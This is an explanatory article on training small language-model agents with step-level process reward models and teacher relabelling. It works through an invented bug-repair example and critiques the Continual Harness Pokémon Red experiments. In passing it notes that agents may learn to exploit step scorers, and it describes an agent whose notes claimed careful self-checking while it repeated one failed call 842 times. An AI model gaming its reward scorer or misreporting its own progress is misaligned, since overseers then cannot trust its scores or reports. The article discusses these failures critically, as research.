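# Scoring agent rollouts with process reward models and relabelling weak stretches with a stronger teacher

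## Agents, rollouts and why the final result teaches too little

A language model works as an agent when a program carries out the commands it writes and returns each result as text, which the model reads before writing the next command. Coding assistants that search a codebase, edit files and run tests work like this, and so do models that shop on websites or play video games. The strongest agents run on very large models. Developers who want a cheaper agent, or one they can host and alter themselves, often train a small open model to do the same job.

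One way to train a small model as an agent uses two other models. The small model, the *student*, attempts a task. A *process reward model* (PRM) scores each step of the attempt, giving low scores where it went badly. A stronger model, the *teacher*, writes the actions it would have taken in those places, and the student trains on these corrections. The Continual Harness paper of May 2026 combined these parts into one loop for an agent playing Pokémon Red, though earlier work covered each part. Two simpler and more obvious methods are to have the student copy the teacher's successful runs, or to reward the student whenever it completes a task. Each has a well-known weakness, which a small invented example can show.

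### A bug repair in eight steps

A web shop's invoices are too high for discounted orders. An agent receives the bug report and access to the code, but it never opens `invoice.py`, the file that contains the bug.

| Step | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the tests | One test fails: the invoice for a discounted order is too high |
| 2 | Search the code for the discount function | Two files use it: `cart.py` and `invoice.py` |
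| 3 | Open `cart.py` | The text of the file, which contains no fault |
| 4 | Edit the discount calculation in `cart.py` | File saved |
| 5 | Run the failing test again | It still fails |
| 6 | Reread `cart.py` | The text of the file, with the edit |
| 7 | Edit `cart.py` a second time | File saved |
| 8 | Submit the repair | The run ends |

A checker then runs the tests on the submitted code. The same test fails, and the run scores 0.

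Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, set out a notation that fits this case. The task description is $x$. At step $t$ the agent produces an *action* $a_t$, which includes both the reasoning it writes and the command it issues, and the environment returns an *observation* $o_t$. The *state* is the history so far:

$$s_t = (x, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

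So $s_3$ consists of the bug report, the first test run and the search with its two hits. The model with weights $\theta$ assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ to each action $a$ it might write after history $s$. The complete record $(x, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_T, o_T)$ is a *rollout*. Here $T = 8$, and the checker gives the rollout a score $R$ of 0 or 1.

The history covers only part of the situation. At step 3, `invoice.py` already contains the fault, but the agent has not read it. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) includes the condition of the environment in the state, because its method restarts runs from the middle and must restore the environment along with the text. A teacher can propose another action for step 3 from the text alone, but testing whether that action would have led to a repair requires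 restoring the codebase to its condition at step 3 and starting a new run from there.

A *window* is a short stretch of consecutive steps, such as steps 3 to 5. Jung and colleagues call this a segment and identify it by its first and last turn.

A run of eight steps is short. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for working out which actions deserve credit for a result, puts agent rollouts at 10 to more than 100 turns. In one software-repair setup it cites, the average rollout was about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes as units).

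### Copying the teacher's successful runs

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training that raises the probability of given target text. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes its loss function as the one that developers already use in pretraining, where a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. The difference is that the prompt does not count towards the loss, so the model learns to write the response and not the text that precedes it. For a target action $\tilde a$ of $m$ tokens in state $s$, the loss is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of those tokens:

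$$\mathcal{L}(\theta; s, \tilde a) = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log \pi_\theta(\tilde a_j \mid s, \tilde a_{<j})$$

Here $\tilde a_{<j}$ stands for the target tokens before the $j$-th. Suppose the target at step 3 is the three-token command to open `invoice.py`, and the student currently gives those tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 + 1.61 + 0.22 = 1.94. Most of it comes from the middle token, where the student gives `cart` a higher probability than the target. If training raises the target token's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the loss drops to 0.84, and the probability of the whole command rises from about 14% to 43%.

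A multi-step run provides many such targets. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) treats each turn as one training pair, with the history up to that turn as the input and the agent's next action as the target. It leaves the environment's text out of the loss because the student gains nothing here from learning to predict text such as test output.

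The simplest way to get pairs of histories and actions is to use the teacher's runs. The teacher attempts a few thousand tasks, the developers keep the runs that pass the tests, and the student trains on every action in them. Every token the teacher wrote is a target, so the student has plenty to learn from, but the histories all come from the teacher's runs rather than the student's own.

At step 3 the teacher opens `invoice.py`, finds the fault, repairs it and submits. The training data then contain many histories that lead straight to the right file, and few or none in which the agent has read `cart.py`, edited it and seen the test fail again. The loss covers only the states in the data, so this training doesn't teach the student what to do at $s_6$, where it has made a useless edit and the test still fails.

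The student will still reach $s_6$, because it copies the teacher imperfectly and will eventually open the wrong file. Its history then differs from those it trained on, which makes another error more likely, and each error takes it further from its training data. This mismatch between the situations a model trained on and those its own actions lead it into is called *covariate shift*. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) traced compounding errors to this mismatch and proposed DAgger, an algorithm in which the student acts and the teacher labels the situations the student reaches. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) illustrates the same process as two paths that diverge from one starting point.

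For language-model agents, the shift comes from unfamiliar material in the model's own history as well as in the codebase. As Lauffer and colleagues point out, the model's input includes all its earlier reasoning and commands. If the student wrote at step 3 that the discount "must" go wrong in the cart, that sentence is still in its input at step 6.

The student has some basis for recovering from a mistake. Its pretraining data includes a great deal about debugging, some of it about abandoning a wrong guess. Teachers also sometimes open the wrong file, recover, and pass the tests, and the filter keeps those runs. But they show recoveries from the teacher's mistakes, and a weaker model makes different mistakes and makes them more often.

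### Rewarding the final result

Reinforcement learning from an outcome reward needs no teacher. The student attempts the task, the checker scores the result, and training makes the actions of successful runs more probable and the actions of failed runs less probable. The student trains on situations from its own runs, including those that involve wrong files, which Li and colleagues consider the method's advantage over copying. But the feedback is less detailed, because the eight steps of the failed repair receive only a single score of 0.

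Many different failures could have produced that 0. The agent might have opened the right file and botched the edit at step 4, or made a correct edit and then undone it at step 7. In the run above, it opened the wrong file at step 3. The checker returns 0 in each case, so the score doesn't show which mistake the agent made.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm of this kind, takes several attempts at the same task, subtracts the group's average reward from the reward of each attempt, and applies the difference to every token the agent wrote in that attempt. In the form that Jung and colleagues use, with $G$ attempts, the difference (called the *advantage*) is

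$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

Suppose the student tries the invoice bug four times and succeeds once. The average reward is 0.25, so the successful run gets +0.75 and each failed run gets −0.25. The standard version described by Lambert also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes the size of these numbers, but every step in a run still gets the same one. In the failed run, running the tests at step 1, the sensible search at step 2 and opening `cart.py` all get −0.25. If the successful run also began with `cart.py` and backed out of it later, that wrong step is rewarded with +0.75.

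A case study in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) shows both errors in runs from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. One agent reached two useful milestones before it failed, and GRPO gave all its actions an advantage of −2.50. Another agent succeeded after a needless detour, and GRPO gave all its actions, including the detour, an advantage of +7.50.

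Over many attempts, some of the credit ends up on the right steps. Suppose all four attempts at the invoice bug begin with the same two steps. Those steps receive +0.75 once and −0.25 three times, which adds up to zero, so training makes them neither more nor less likely (leaving aside adjustments for the length of each run). Training has a net effect only where the successful run differs from the others, which is why an outcome reward can teach anything about single steps. But this works cleanly only if the attempts differ at step 3 and agree elsewhere, and real attempts differ in many places. Zhang calls uniform credit a crude approximation that still works for shorter runs but gives the learner less information as runs grow, because a single wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

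A second gap appears when all four attempts fail. The average is 0, every advantage is 0 − 0 = 0, and the student learns nothing from the group, even if one failed attempt was much better than another. The advantages are also all 0 if all four succeed. *My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 59–64% of the groups in its preliminary ALFWorld runs, every attempt had the same outcome. A small model given tasks well above its level will produce mostly all-failed groups, so it will learn little from the tasks where it has most to learn.

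### Scoring the steps, and the loop

An outcome reward is one score for a whole rollout. A process reward is a score for each step. For the invoice bug, on a scale from 0 to 1, a process reward model might give these (invented) scores:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | | | | | | | | 0 |
| Process reward | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

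The score drops at step 3, where the run went wrong. It recovers to 0.7 at step 5 because running the test again was reasonable, even though the edit it checked was pointless. These scores are available even when every attempt at the task has failed.

Process rewards are less reliable than outcome rewards. The checker gets the outcome reward by running the tests, but for a process reward a person or a model has to judge whether opening `cart.py` was a mistake, often with no test to settle the matter. Zhu and colleagues treat the final reward as the only judgement in their system that is guaranteed to be correct. Jung and colleagues warn that a model's judgements of intermediate steps may be inaccurate or become unreliable as the agent changes during training, and that the agent may learn to exploit them. Using a process reward therefore means replacing a sparse signal that is mostly right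 with a dense one that is sometimes wrong. Whether this helps depends on how often the scores are wrong and how training uses them.

In reinforcement learning, a score makes the student's actions more or less probable. In this loop, the score only marks where the student needs help, and the teacher provides it. Copying trains the student on the teacher's situations and actions, while reinforcement learning uses the student's own. Like DAgger, the loop pairs the student's situations with the teacher's actions. It uses the scorer to choose which situations the teacher relabels.

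The method has four stages. First, the student *runs*, attempting the repair and producing a rollout of eight steps. Then the process reward model *scores* the steps, and the low scores at steps 3 and 4 mark a window for the teacher to *relabel*. Given the history $s_3$, the teacher writes the command to open `invoice.py`. Given $s_4$, which already includes the text of `cart.py`, it might write that `cart.py` looks correct and that `invoice.py` is the place to look. The teacher's own successful runs seldom contain examples like this second one. Finally, the developers *fine-tune* the student on the new pairs of history and action, using the SFT loss or a softened form of it, and the student attempts tasks again.

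## A complete run of the loop on Pokémon Red

Pokémon Red is a Game Boy role-playing game from 1996. The player explores a map, talks to characters, fights turn-based battles and collects badges from eight gym leaders. In *Continual Harness*, Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the loop of running, scoring, relabelling and fine-tuning to train Gemma-4, an open model from Google, on the game. The training experiment is a small part of the paper, which is mostly about a harness that a model rewrites while it plays.

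At each step the agent receives a screenshot and a text map of the tiles around the player, then writes its reasoning and a command that presses one or more of eight buttons. The harness supplies four editable parts: the system prompt, helper agents for jobs such as battles, saved skills such as a route-finding program, and a memory of notes. At regular intervals the *Refiner*, a separate call to a language model, checks the latest stretch of play for problems, such as walking in circles or failed commands, and edits all four parts while the game continues.

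### The warm-up

Gemma-4 could barely operate this harness at first, so Karten and colleagues prepared it in two stages. They had Gemini-3.1-pro, a much stronger Google model, play through the harness and saved each screenshot and prompt with Gemini's response. They then fine-tuned four sizes of Gemma-4 on these examples with LoRA, in one pass at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. LoRA uses less compute and memory than full fine-tuning because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. This stage trains Gemma to imitate Gemini, using only situations from Gemini's play.

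The second stage, offline GRPO, also used only Gemini's situations. The student wrote four candidate responses for each one. A smaller Gemini model, Gemini-3-flash, scored each candidate separately, giving 0.6 for a correct action and 0.4 for a valid format. Training then favoured the candidates that scored above the average of their four. The emulator never ran the candidates, so the student wasn't trained on the consequences of its own choices. This stage took 590 updates. Karten and colleagues also tried a version with a four-part heuristic reward in place of Gemini's scores.

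They checked the results on 20 held-out transitions from Pokémon Red:

| Measure | 31B untrained | 31B after SFT | 26B untrained | 26B after GRPO, heuristic reward | 26B after GRPO, Gemini's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid command format | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Actionable response | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Relevance of the action | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
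| Similarity of reasoning | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Grounding | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Hallucination | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.40 | not given |

31B and 26B are model sizes, in billions of weights. SFT raised the rate of valid commands tenfold, but half of the commands were still malformed. We can't tell from the table whether GRPO added anything, because the SFT results are for one model size and the GRPO results are for another. Also, with 20 transitions, a difference of 0.10 may amount to only two responses.

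The hallucination figure got worse after SFT, rising from 0.00 to 0.30 for the 31B model. In the matching tests on Pokémon Emerald, a later game in the series, it rose from 0.05 to 0.50 for the same model and from 0.05 to 0.55 for the 26B model. Karten and colleagues don't define the measure, but presumably it counts responses that assert something false about the game. On Emerald, the 31B model's actionable responses fell from 0.55 to 0.35 while hallucination rose, which doesn't fit the explanation that an untrained model gets less wrong because it commits itself to less. Gemini's responses may mention details that Gemma-4 can't make out in the screenshot, and the student may have learned to supply such details whether it saw them or not. Karten and colleagues don't test this.

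The two smallest students reached a low training loss on the teacher's data but produced almost no valid commands when given the full harness prompt, so training loss was a poor predictor of whether a student could play.

Karten and colleagues cite these tables to support their claim that neither warm-up stage led to meaningful progress through the game, but the tables cover single responses and contain no milestone counts for the warmed-up Gemma-4 students. A student with half its commands malformed would certainly play badly. The tables don't show how far it would get in a long game, though, and that matters for the results below.

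### One iteration

Each iteration begins with a 256-step rollout in a single game. The Refiner edits the harness during the rollout, so the student may finish with a different prompt and skills than it started with. Gitpedia's *Continual harness*, a copy of the documentation for the released code, lists a default of 50 steps between revisions, which would mean about five revisions per rollout. Karten and colleagues don't report the interval or the Refiner model used in the training runs. In the paper's other experiments, the agent and the Refiner were the same model. But if a Gemini model revised the harness here, the student was also getting help from a stronger model through its prompt and notes.

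Gemini-3-flash then scores the steps. The reward is a weighted sum of four judgements, on progress ($p$), correctness of the action ($a$), quality of reasoning ($q$) and format ($f$):

$$r = 0.4\,p + 0.3\,a + 0.2\,q + 0.1\,f$$

Suppose the player is inside a house and has to leave by a door at the bottom of the screen, with a table partly in the way. Here are three invented steps, on the assumption that each judgement runs from 0 to 1:

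| Step | $p$ | $a$ | $q$ | $f$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks down to the door, with brief reasoning | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Steps sideways round the table, with no reasoning | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Walks up into the wall, after a clear argument that the exit is north | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |

The last step achieves nothing but still scores 0.3, only 0.1 less than a necessary sidestep. That score depends on the scorer rewarding clear reasoning even when its conclusion is false. A stricter scorer would give the reasoning a lower score, but Karten and colleagues don't say how the scorer is instructed to handle this.

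Agents playing Pokémon games can reason fluently while taking useless actions. The same paper describes a Gemini agent playing Pokémon Yellow Legacy in August 2025 that tried to fly to the Power Plant, which the game doesn't allow. The agent wrote a menu tool, called it incorrectly and repeated the identical call 842 times. The loop lasted 1,003 turns, or about three and a half hours. Meanwhile, the agent wrote in its notes that it was testing its assumptions and watching for confirmation bias. A scorer that gave credit for such reasoning would have rated those turns too highly.

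Low-scoring windows go to Gemini-3.1-pro, which writes the response it would have given in each situation. The description doesn't give the score below which a window counts as low, the length of a window or the number of examples a typical rollout yields. In the example above, a cut-off of 0.25 would send the teacher none of the three steps, 0.35 would send it the walk into the wall, and 0.5 would also send it the sidestep, even though that was a good move.

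Two details of the scorer are unclear. Karten and colleagues call it "pairwise" and cite *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which a scorer judges each action together with the state that follows it. The pair may therefore be an action and its result. It could also be two steps that the scorer compares, though the paper's notation gives each step its own score. The scorer also has a "stride" of 8, which might mean that the scoring window moves forward eight steps at a time, giving about 32 windows per rollout. It might instead mean that the scorer pairs steps eight apart, or that it judges only every eighth step, which would leave seven out of eight steps without their own scores.

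The student then makes three passes (epochs) through the corrected examples at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, a quarter of the warm-up rate. Karten and colleagues call this update "soft SFT" but give no formula, so "soft" could refer to the targets, the example weights or just the gentle training settings.

Finally, the program saves the emulator's state, and the next iteration starts from there. If the student ends a rollout lost in a cave, the updated student begins in the same spot. The training data therefore come from whatever is holding the student up, which is a sensible place to look for corrections, but a student stuck for several iterations trains on little else. Keeping examples from earlier iterations would help, and the runs differed in whether and how they kept them.

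### Milestones and rewards

Karten and colleagues ran several training jobs in parallel and plotted the five they call the advancing runs. Some began at the start of the game, while others loaded a saved game at milestone 24, where the player beats a rival in Cerulean City, or milestone 30, where the player meets the character Bill. All five got further during training. Progress came in bursts separated by flat stretches of several iterations, and it looked much the same from early and late starting points. They call the progress "sustained" but give no figure for any run in the text; the net gains appear only as labels on the plot.

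These milestones are smaller than those in the rest of the paper, where Karten and colleagues count 18 in Pokémon Red up to the third gym badge. Milestones 24 and 30 both come before that badge, so the training runs must use a finer list. The short journey between the rival and Bill accounts for six points on this scale, so a gain of a few points may mean a modest advance. The plot also marks some advances as verified by a "judge", which could be a program that reads the game's memory or another language model.

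The scorer's average reward went up and down in every run. The largest gains followed several iterations in a row with rewards near or above 0.40, mixed with weaker ones. This is partly because of the reward formula, in which progress makes up 40% of the reward, so a student that is moving through the game scores higher for that reason alone.

A reward of 0.40 is also close to what a player could earn without making any progress. If every step walked into a wall but was well argued and well formatted, the rollout would average 0.3. The student could also raise its reward without choosing better actions. If its share of valid commands rose from 50% to 100% and its reasoning score from 0.3 to 0.6, the average would rise by 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.11. Training on Gemini's tidy responses could easily have this effect. Karten and colleagues refer readers to a section for a breakdown of the reward by component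 at each iteration, but that section describes only the total.

When a job stopped and resumed from a checkpoint, the reward fell in the first iteration and recovered within two or three. Karten and colleagues treat the dip as a side effect of the way they resume runs but don't identify the cause. They note that students still reached new milestones in these low-reward iterations, which is reassuring about the students but raises some doubt about how well the scorer tracks progress.

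### Other explanations for the progress

The paper makes two comparisons with models outside the training loop. An untrained Gemma-4 never got past its starting milestone. Qwen3.5, an open model from another developer, was tested at 27 and 35 billion weights without the SFT warm-up. It produced commands that the harness could read but never left the starting area. Karten and colleagues conclude that the rollout procedure alone doesn't create the progress. The Qwen3.5 result does show that valid commands and a self-revising harness aren't enough for every model to make progress. But Qwen3.5 differs from the trained students in family, warm-up and training, so the comparison can't show which of these differences mattered.

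Neither comparison includes the warmed-up student with its weights frozen. Such a student would play as many steps as the trained one, from the same saved positions and with the same Refiner, and it would have two advantages unrelated to fine-tuning. The first is playing time. The game position carries over and most milestones are permanent, so a player who wanders long enough will pass some of them.

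Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose a frozen student has a 5% chance of reaching a new milestone in any 256-step rollout. Over 20 rollouts, its chance of advancing at least once is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

If eight such students played, about five would advance, and a plot of those five alone would show only rising lines. Karten and colleagues don't say how many jobs failed to advance, so the total is unknown. Bursts of progress wouldn't rule out luck and time either, because a player who finally finds the way out of a cave may pass several easy milestones soon afterwards. Large gains in most of the jobs would be much harder to explain that way.

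The second advantage is the changing harness. New notes and skills can help a model whose weights stay the same, as they did for Gemini 3 Pro in the paper's main experiments. But on Emerald, the weaker Gemini Flash-Lite reached 20% of the milestones with a bare harness and 13% or less with the self-revising one. A student as weak as the warmed-up Gemma-4 might gain nothing from the revisions, so the harness could account for much of the progress or none of it.

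The paper also has no run without the scorer-guided relabelling. Training the student on its own high-scoring steps instead would show whether it needs the teacher's corrections, and having Gemini relabel randomly chosen windows would show whether the scorer picks better windows than chance. The five plotted runs can't replace these missing runs, and they aren't repeats of one another. They differ in starting point, amount of relabelled data and how that data accumulates, and one used a teacher prompt that also listed completed objectives.

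Fine-tuning probably helped, since the untrained model made no progress and a student that gets half its commands wrong can learn a lot from a few hundred well-formed examples. However, the improvement might have come mostly from learning to write valid commands, which would need neither a scorer nor a teacher that understands the game.

It is unclear which model was the student. Karten and colleagues say they began the training runs with the 26B model after SFT. But in the caption to their Pokémon Red results, they give the 31B model as the starting point and explain that the 26B model's Red fine-tune was "degenerate" when they evaluated it. They may have started from a 26B model trained on Emerald, which wrote valid commands 95% of the time in the Emerald tests, but they don't say so. Unlike the 31B, the 26B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its weights for each token.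 Before this training, it generated text about eight times as fast as the 31B. It is also unclear whether offline GRPO was used to prepare the starting model. The main text lists it as part of the preparation, but both descriptions of the starting model mention only SFT, and the tables have no GRPO results for the 31B.

### Experiments that separate the harness from the weights

Two later studies include the kind of comparison that the Pokémon runs lack. In *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models*, Yu, Bi and colleagues (2026) worked with seven business tasks, including payroll auditing, browser automation and code refactoring. The student was Qwen3-Coder, an open model with 30 billion weights, and the teacher was Gemini-3.1-pro, as in the Pokémon loop. They first improved the harness without changing the student's weights, which raised average success on held-out tasks from 29.2% to 78.0%.

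They then tried two ways of training the student within the improved harness. First, they fine-tuned it on a mix of Gemini's successful runs and its own, which lowered success to 63.1%. In the second method, they found the turn where one of the student's runs went wrong, had Gemini rewrite only that turn, and trained the student on the correction. Success reached 79.7%. The 1.7-point gain over the frozen student could be noise, since the standard errors on the two averages are about 1.0 and 0.7. The 16.6-point advantage over the first method is far too large to be noise.

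Nearly all of the improvement in Yu and colleagues' study came from the harness, with the weights frozen. If the Pokémon runs were similar, fine-tuning would have contributed little to the rise in the plotted lines. However, Yu and colleagues used very different tasks and had an agent locate the faulty turn, whereas Karten and colleagues used weighted step scores.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a different balance in *WHALE*. They compared training only the weights of small Qwen3.5 agents, changing only the harness, and alternating between the two. On questions that required searching Wikipedia, harness changes alone matched the best result from weight training, with far fewer rollouts. On mathematics, harness changes had almost no effect until after a little weight training. Alternating beat either method alone on both of these tasks and on chess puzzles, the only other domain they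 tried.

Kim and colleagues alternate because simultaneous changes make it hard to tell which one caused an improvement. The Pokémon loop has this problem, since the Refiner edits the harness within each iteration and fine-tuning changes the weights between iterations. A rise in reward from one iteration to the next could come from better weights, better notes or an easier part of the game.

Karten and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't train for long enough to see where progress levels off, and that they didn't compare their method with one that restarts the game between iterations. With restarts, every student would face the same stretch of the game. This would remove the advantage of time, so the milestones would measure skill more directly.

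### Code and later work

The released code doesn't answer these questions. Its documentation mentions the training loop in one sentence and otherwise covers the harness, the emulators and the commands for running an agent. The directory listing shows no scorer, relabelling program or fine-tuning script. Another group could rerun the harness experiments, but to reproduce the training it would have to guess the cut-off for low scores, the window length and the form of the soft update.

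In a follow-up post, also titled *Continual Harness*, Feng, Karten and colleagues (2026) tested the harness on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to discover. Using Gemini-3.1-pro with frozen weights, the harness scored 20.54% on the 25 public games, against 8.25% for another self-improving harness with the same model. They report no new training runs, but aim to train open models to use and improve the harness in future work.

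## What a step score means and how a scorer is built

In the invoice example, opening `cart.py` had an invented score of 0.2 and rerunning the test had 0.7. What these scores mean depends on the scorer, because researchers use "process reward" for at least three quantities: whether a step is correct, how likely the run is to succeed after it, and how much the step changed that likelihood. A scorer built for one of these can look badly wrong to someone who reads its output as another.

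### Correctness, value and progress

A *correctness* score is the probability that a step is valid, given the steps before it. If $c_t = 1$ marks a correct step and $c_t = 0$ an incorrect one, a scorer with weights $\phi$ estimates

$$P_\phi(c_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t)$$

A *value* score is the chance that the run will succeed if the student takes this action and then carries on in its usual way. With a final reward $R$ of 0 or 1, this is the expected reward:

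$$Q^\pi(s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R \mid s_t, a_t]$$

A *progress* score compares that chance with the student's chance before it chose the action:

$$A^\pi(s_t, a_t) = Q^\pi(s_t, a_t) - V^\pi(s_t), \qquad V^\pi(s_t) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s_t)\, Q^\pi(s_t, a)$$

Suppose that at step 3 the student opens `cart.py` 80% of the time and `invoice.py` 20% of the time, and that it goes on to succeed in 15% of runs after the first choice and 65% after the second. Then $V = 0.8 \times 0.15 + 0.2 \times 0.65 = 0.25$. Opening `cart.py` has a progress score of −0.10, and opening `invoice.py` has +0.40. Here are all three scores for the middle of the failed run, again with invented numbers:

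| Step | Correct? | Value | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Open `cart.py` | Yes | 0.15 | −0.10 |
| 4. Edit `cart.py` | No | 0.08 | −0.07 |
| 5. Run the failing test again | Yes | 0.10 | +0.02 |

The three scores differ on step 5. The step is correct, because any careful programmer would rerun the test after an edit. Its value is low because the student is working in the wrong file and seldom recovers from that. Its progress is slightly positive because the failed test gives the student a reason to look elsewhere. The scores also differ on step 3, because reading one of the two files that use the discount function was a reasonable move that happened to lower the chance of success. A scorer of correctness would flag only step 4, a scorer of progress would flag steps 3 and 4, and a scorer of value would flag steps 3, 4 and 5.

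Value and progress also depend on which model is acting. A strong model that opened `cart.py` first would find no fault there and try the other file, so the same action might barely lower the value. For the same reason, the scores go out of date as the student improves.

*Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) sorts earlier work along these lines. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues, 2023) scored correctness, and a method called Math-Shepherd scored value. Yuan and colleagues score progress, which they calculate as the value after a step minus the value after the previous step. In mathematics this matches the formula above, because nothing happens between steps. An agent, however, receives an observation between steps. If the tests at step 1 print an error that names `invoice.py`, the chance of success jumps before the agent takes step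 2, but the subtraction credits the jump to step 2.

The reward on Pokémon Red added judgements of progress and correctness together, so it doesn't correspond to any one of the three.

### Labels from people

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, people labelled the steps of mathematical solutions, and a model learned to predict their labels. Such a scorer takes the problem and the steps so far and returns the probability that the latest step is correct.

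Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, describe the usual training target, which is the position $j$ of the first wrong step. The scorer's probability for that position is

$$P_\phi(j) = P_\phi(c_j = 0)\prod_{t<j} P_\phi(c_t = 1)$$

If a scorer gives steps 1 to 4 of the invoice repair correctness probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the probability it assigns to the first error being at step 4 is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.3) ≈ 0.48. If a person has marked step 4 as the first error, training increases this probability.

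The labels stop at the first error because a later step may follow validly from a false one, which makes its correctness ambiguous. This convention suits mathematics better than agent runs. Rerunning the test at step 5 is sensible whatever happened at step 4, and a loop that relabels several stretches of a run needs scores beyond the first mistake. Human labels are also expensive, and most later methods try to do without them.

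### Average success over sampled runs

Math-Shepherd replaces the human with a model that writes several continuations from each partial solution and a program that checks their final answers. Yuan and colleagues describe two ways to turn the results into a label. A *soft* label is the share of continuations that succeed. A *hard* label is 1 if any succeeds and 0 otherwise.

Hard labels can count a step as good even when the student rarely succeeds after it. If the student succeeds in 15% of runs after opening `cart.py`, the chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds is $1 - 0.85^8 \approx 0.73$, so this step would usually count as good. Soft labels are noisy. With eight continuations before the step and eight after it, the difference between the two success rates has a standard error of about 0.20, twice the 0.10 drop the label is meant to detect. Cutting the error to 0.05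 would take about 126 continuations at each point.

Yuan and colleagues also object that soft labels underestimate value on hard problems, where a weak model rarely finds a correct answer. This is true if the label is meant to measure value for a stronger model, but the success rate is an unbiased estimate for the model that wrote the continuations.

Neither kind of label measures whether a step is correct, because a wrong step can still lead to a right answer if the model later notices the mistake or makes a second one that cancels it. The sampling also takes a lot of computation. A ten-step solution with eight continuations per step needs 80 extra attempts, and Yuan and colleagues report that the method takes 38.8 times the computation needed to train a scorer of whole solutions.

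For an agent, each continuation also requires restoring the environment to its condition in the middle of the run. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, avoids this with a method called AgentPRM, which runs the student from the start many times on the same tasks. It then pools the runs that reached the same state and took the same action, and averages their later rewards:

$$\hat Q(s,a) = \frac{1}{|G(s,a)|} \sum_{\tau \in G(s,a)} \; \sum_{k=t}^{T-1} \gamma^{k-t} r_k$$

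$G(s,a)$ is the set of runs that passed through that state and action, and $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, usually zero until the end. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes a later success count slightly less. If 20 runs open `cart.py` after the same first two steps and 3 of them succeed, the target is 0.15 before discounting.

The scorer is a language model that takes in the history and the action and returns a number between 0 and 1. Its loss is

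$$\mathcal{L} = -\hat Q \log Q_\phi(s,a) - (1 - \hat Q)\log\left(1 - Q_\phi(s,a)\right)$$

For a target of 0.15, the loss is 0.69 if the scorer predicts 0.5 and falls to its minimum of 0.42 if it predicts 0.15.

The state includes the whole history, so exact repeats become rare as runs grow longer. When only one run has passed through a state, the target is that run's discounted result, so every such step in a failed run gets 0. The scorer must then learn which of those steps were bad from similarities between runs.

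Choudhury tested AgentPRM on ALFWorld, the household simulation, using Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights as both agent and scorer. In each of three rounds, Choudhury collected 10,000 runs, trained a scorer on them, and trained the agent to prefer actions the scorer rated highly. Success on unfamiliar games rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, then 85.8%, then 88.1%. The final agent reached 91.0% when it proposed 16 responses at every step and took the highest-scoring one. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reached 65.7% with the same prompt but without this training.

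The main comparison has no agent trained on the outcome reward alone, so it doesn't show how much the step scores added to ordinary reinforcement learning. Choosing the best of 16 responses raised the success rate of the starting agent, which had only had supervised fine-tuning, by just three points, to 67.9%. The first scorer was evidently much more useful for training the agent than for correcting its choices at run time.

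A second method in the same paper, InversePRM, learns from expert runs and needs no outcome reward. It treats the expert's steps as positive examples and the student's as negative ones, then fits a scorer so that $Q(s,a) - \gamma Q(s',a')$ separates the two, where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is an action the student would take there. With 10,000 expert runs, this produced an agent that succeeded on 86.6% of games, against 63.4% for supervised fine-tuning on the same runs. A developer who already has the teacher's successful runs could build a scorer this way. But the method treats all the student's steps as negative, including the good ones, so the scorer might give a low score to a sensible step that an expert seldom needs, such as rerunning a test after a useless edit.

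### Absolute and pairwise scores

AgentPRM predicts an absolute number for each action. A scorer can also learn from comparisons, usually with the Bradley–Terry model. This model gives every action a score and converts the difference between two scores into the probability that one action is better:

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\left(Q(a) - Q(b)\right) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(Q(a) - Q(b))}}$$

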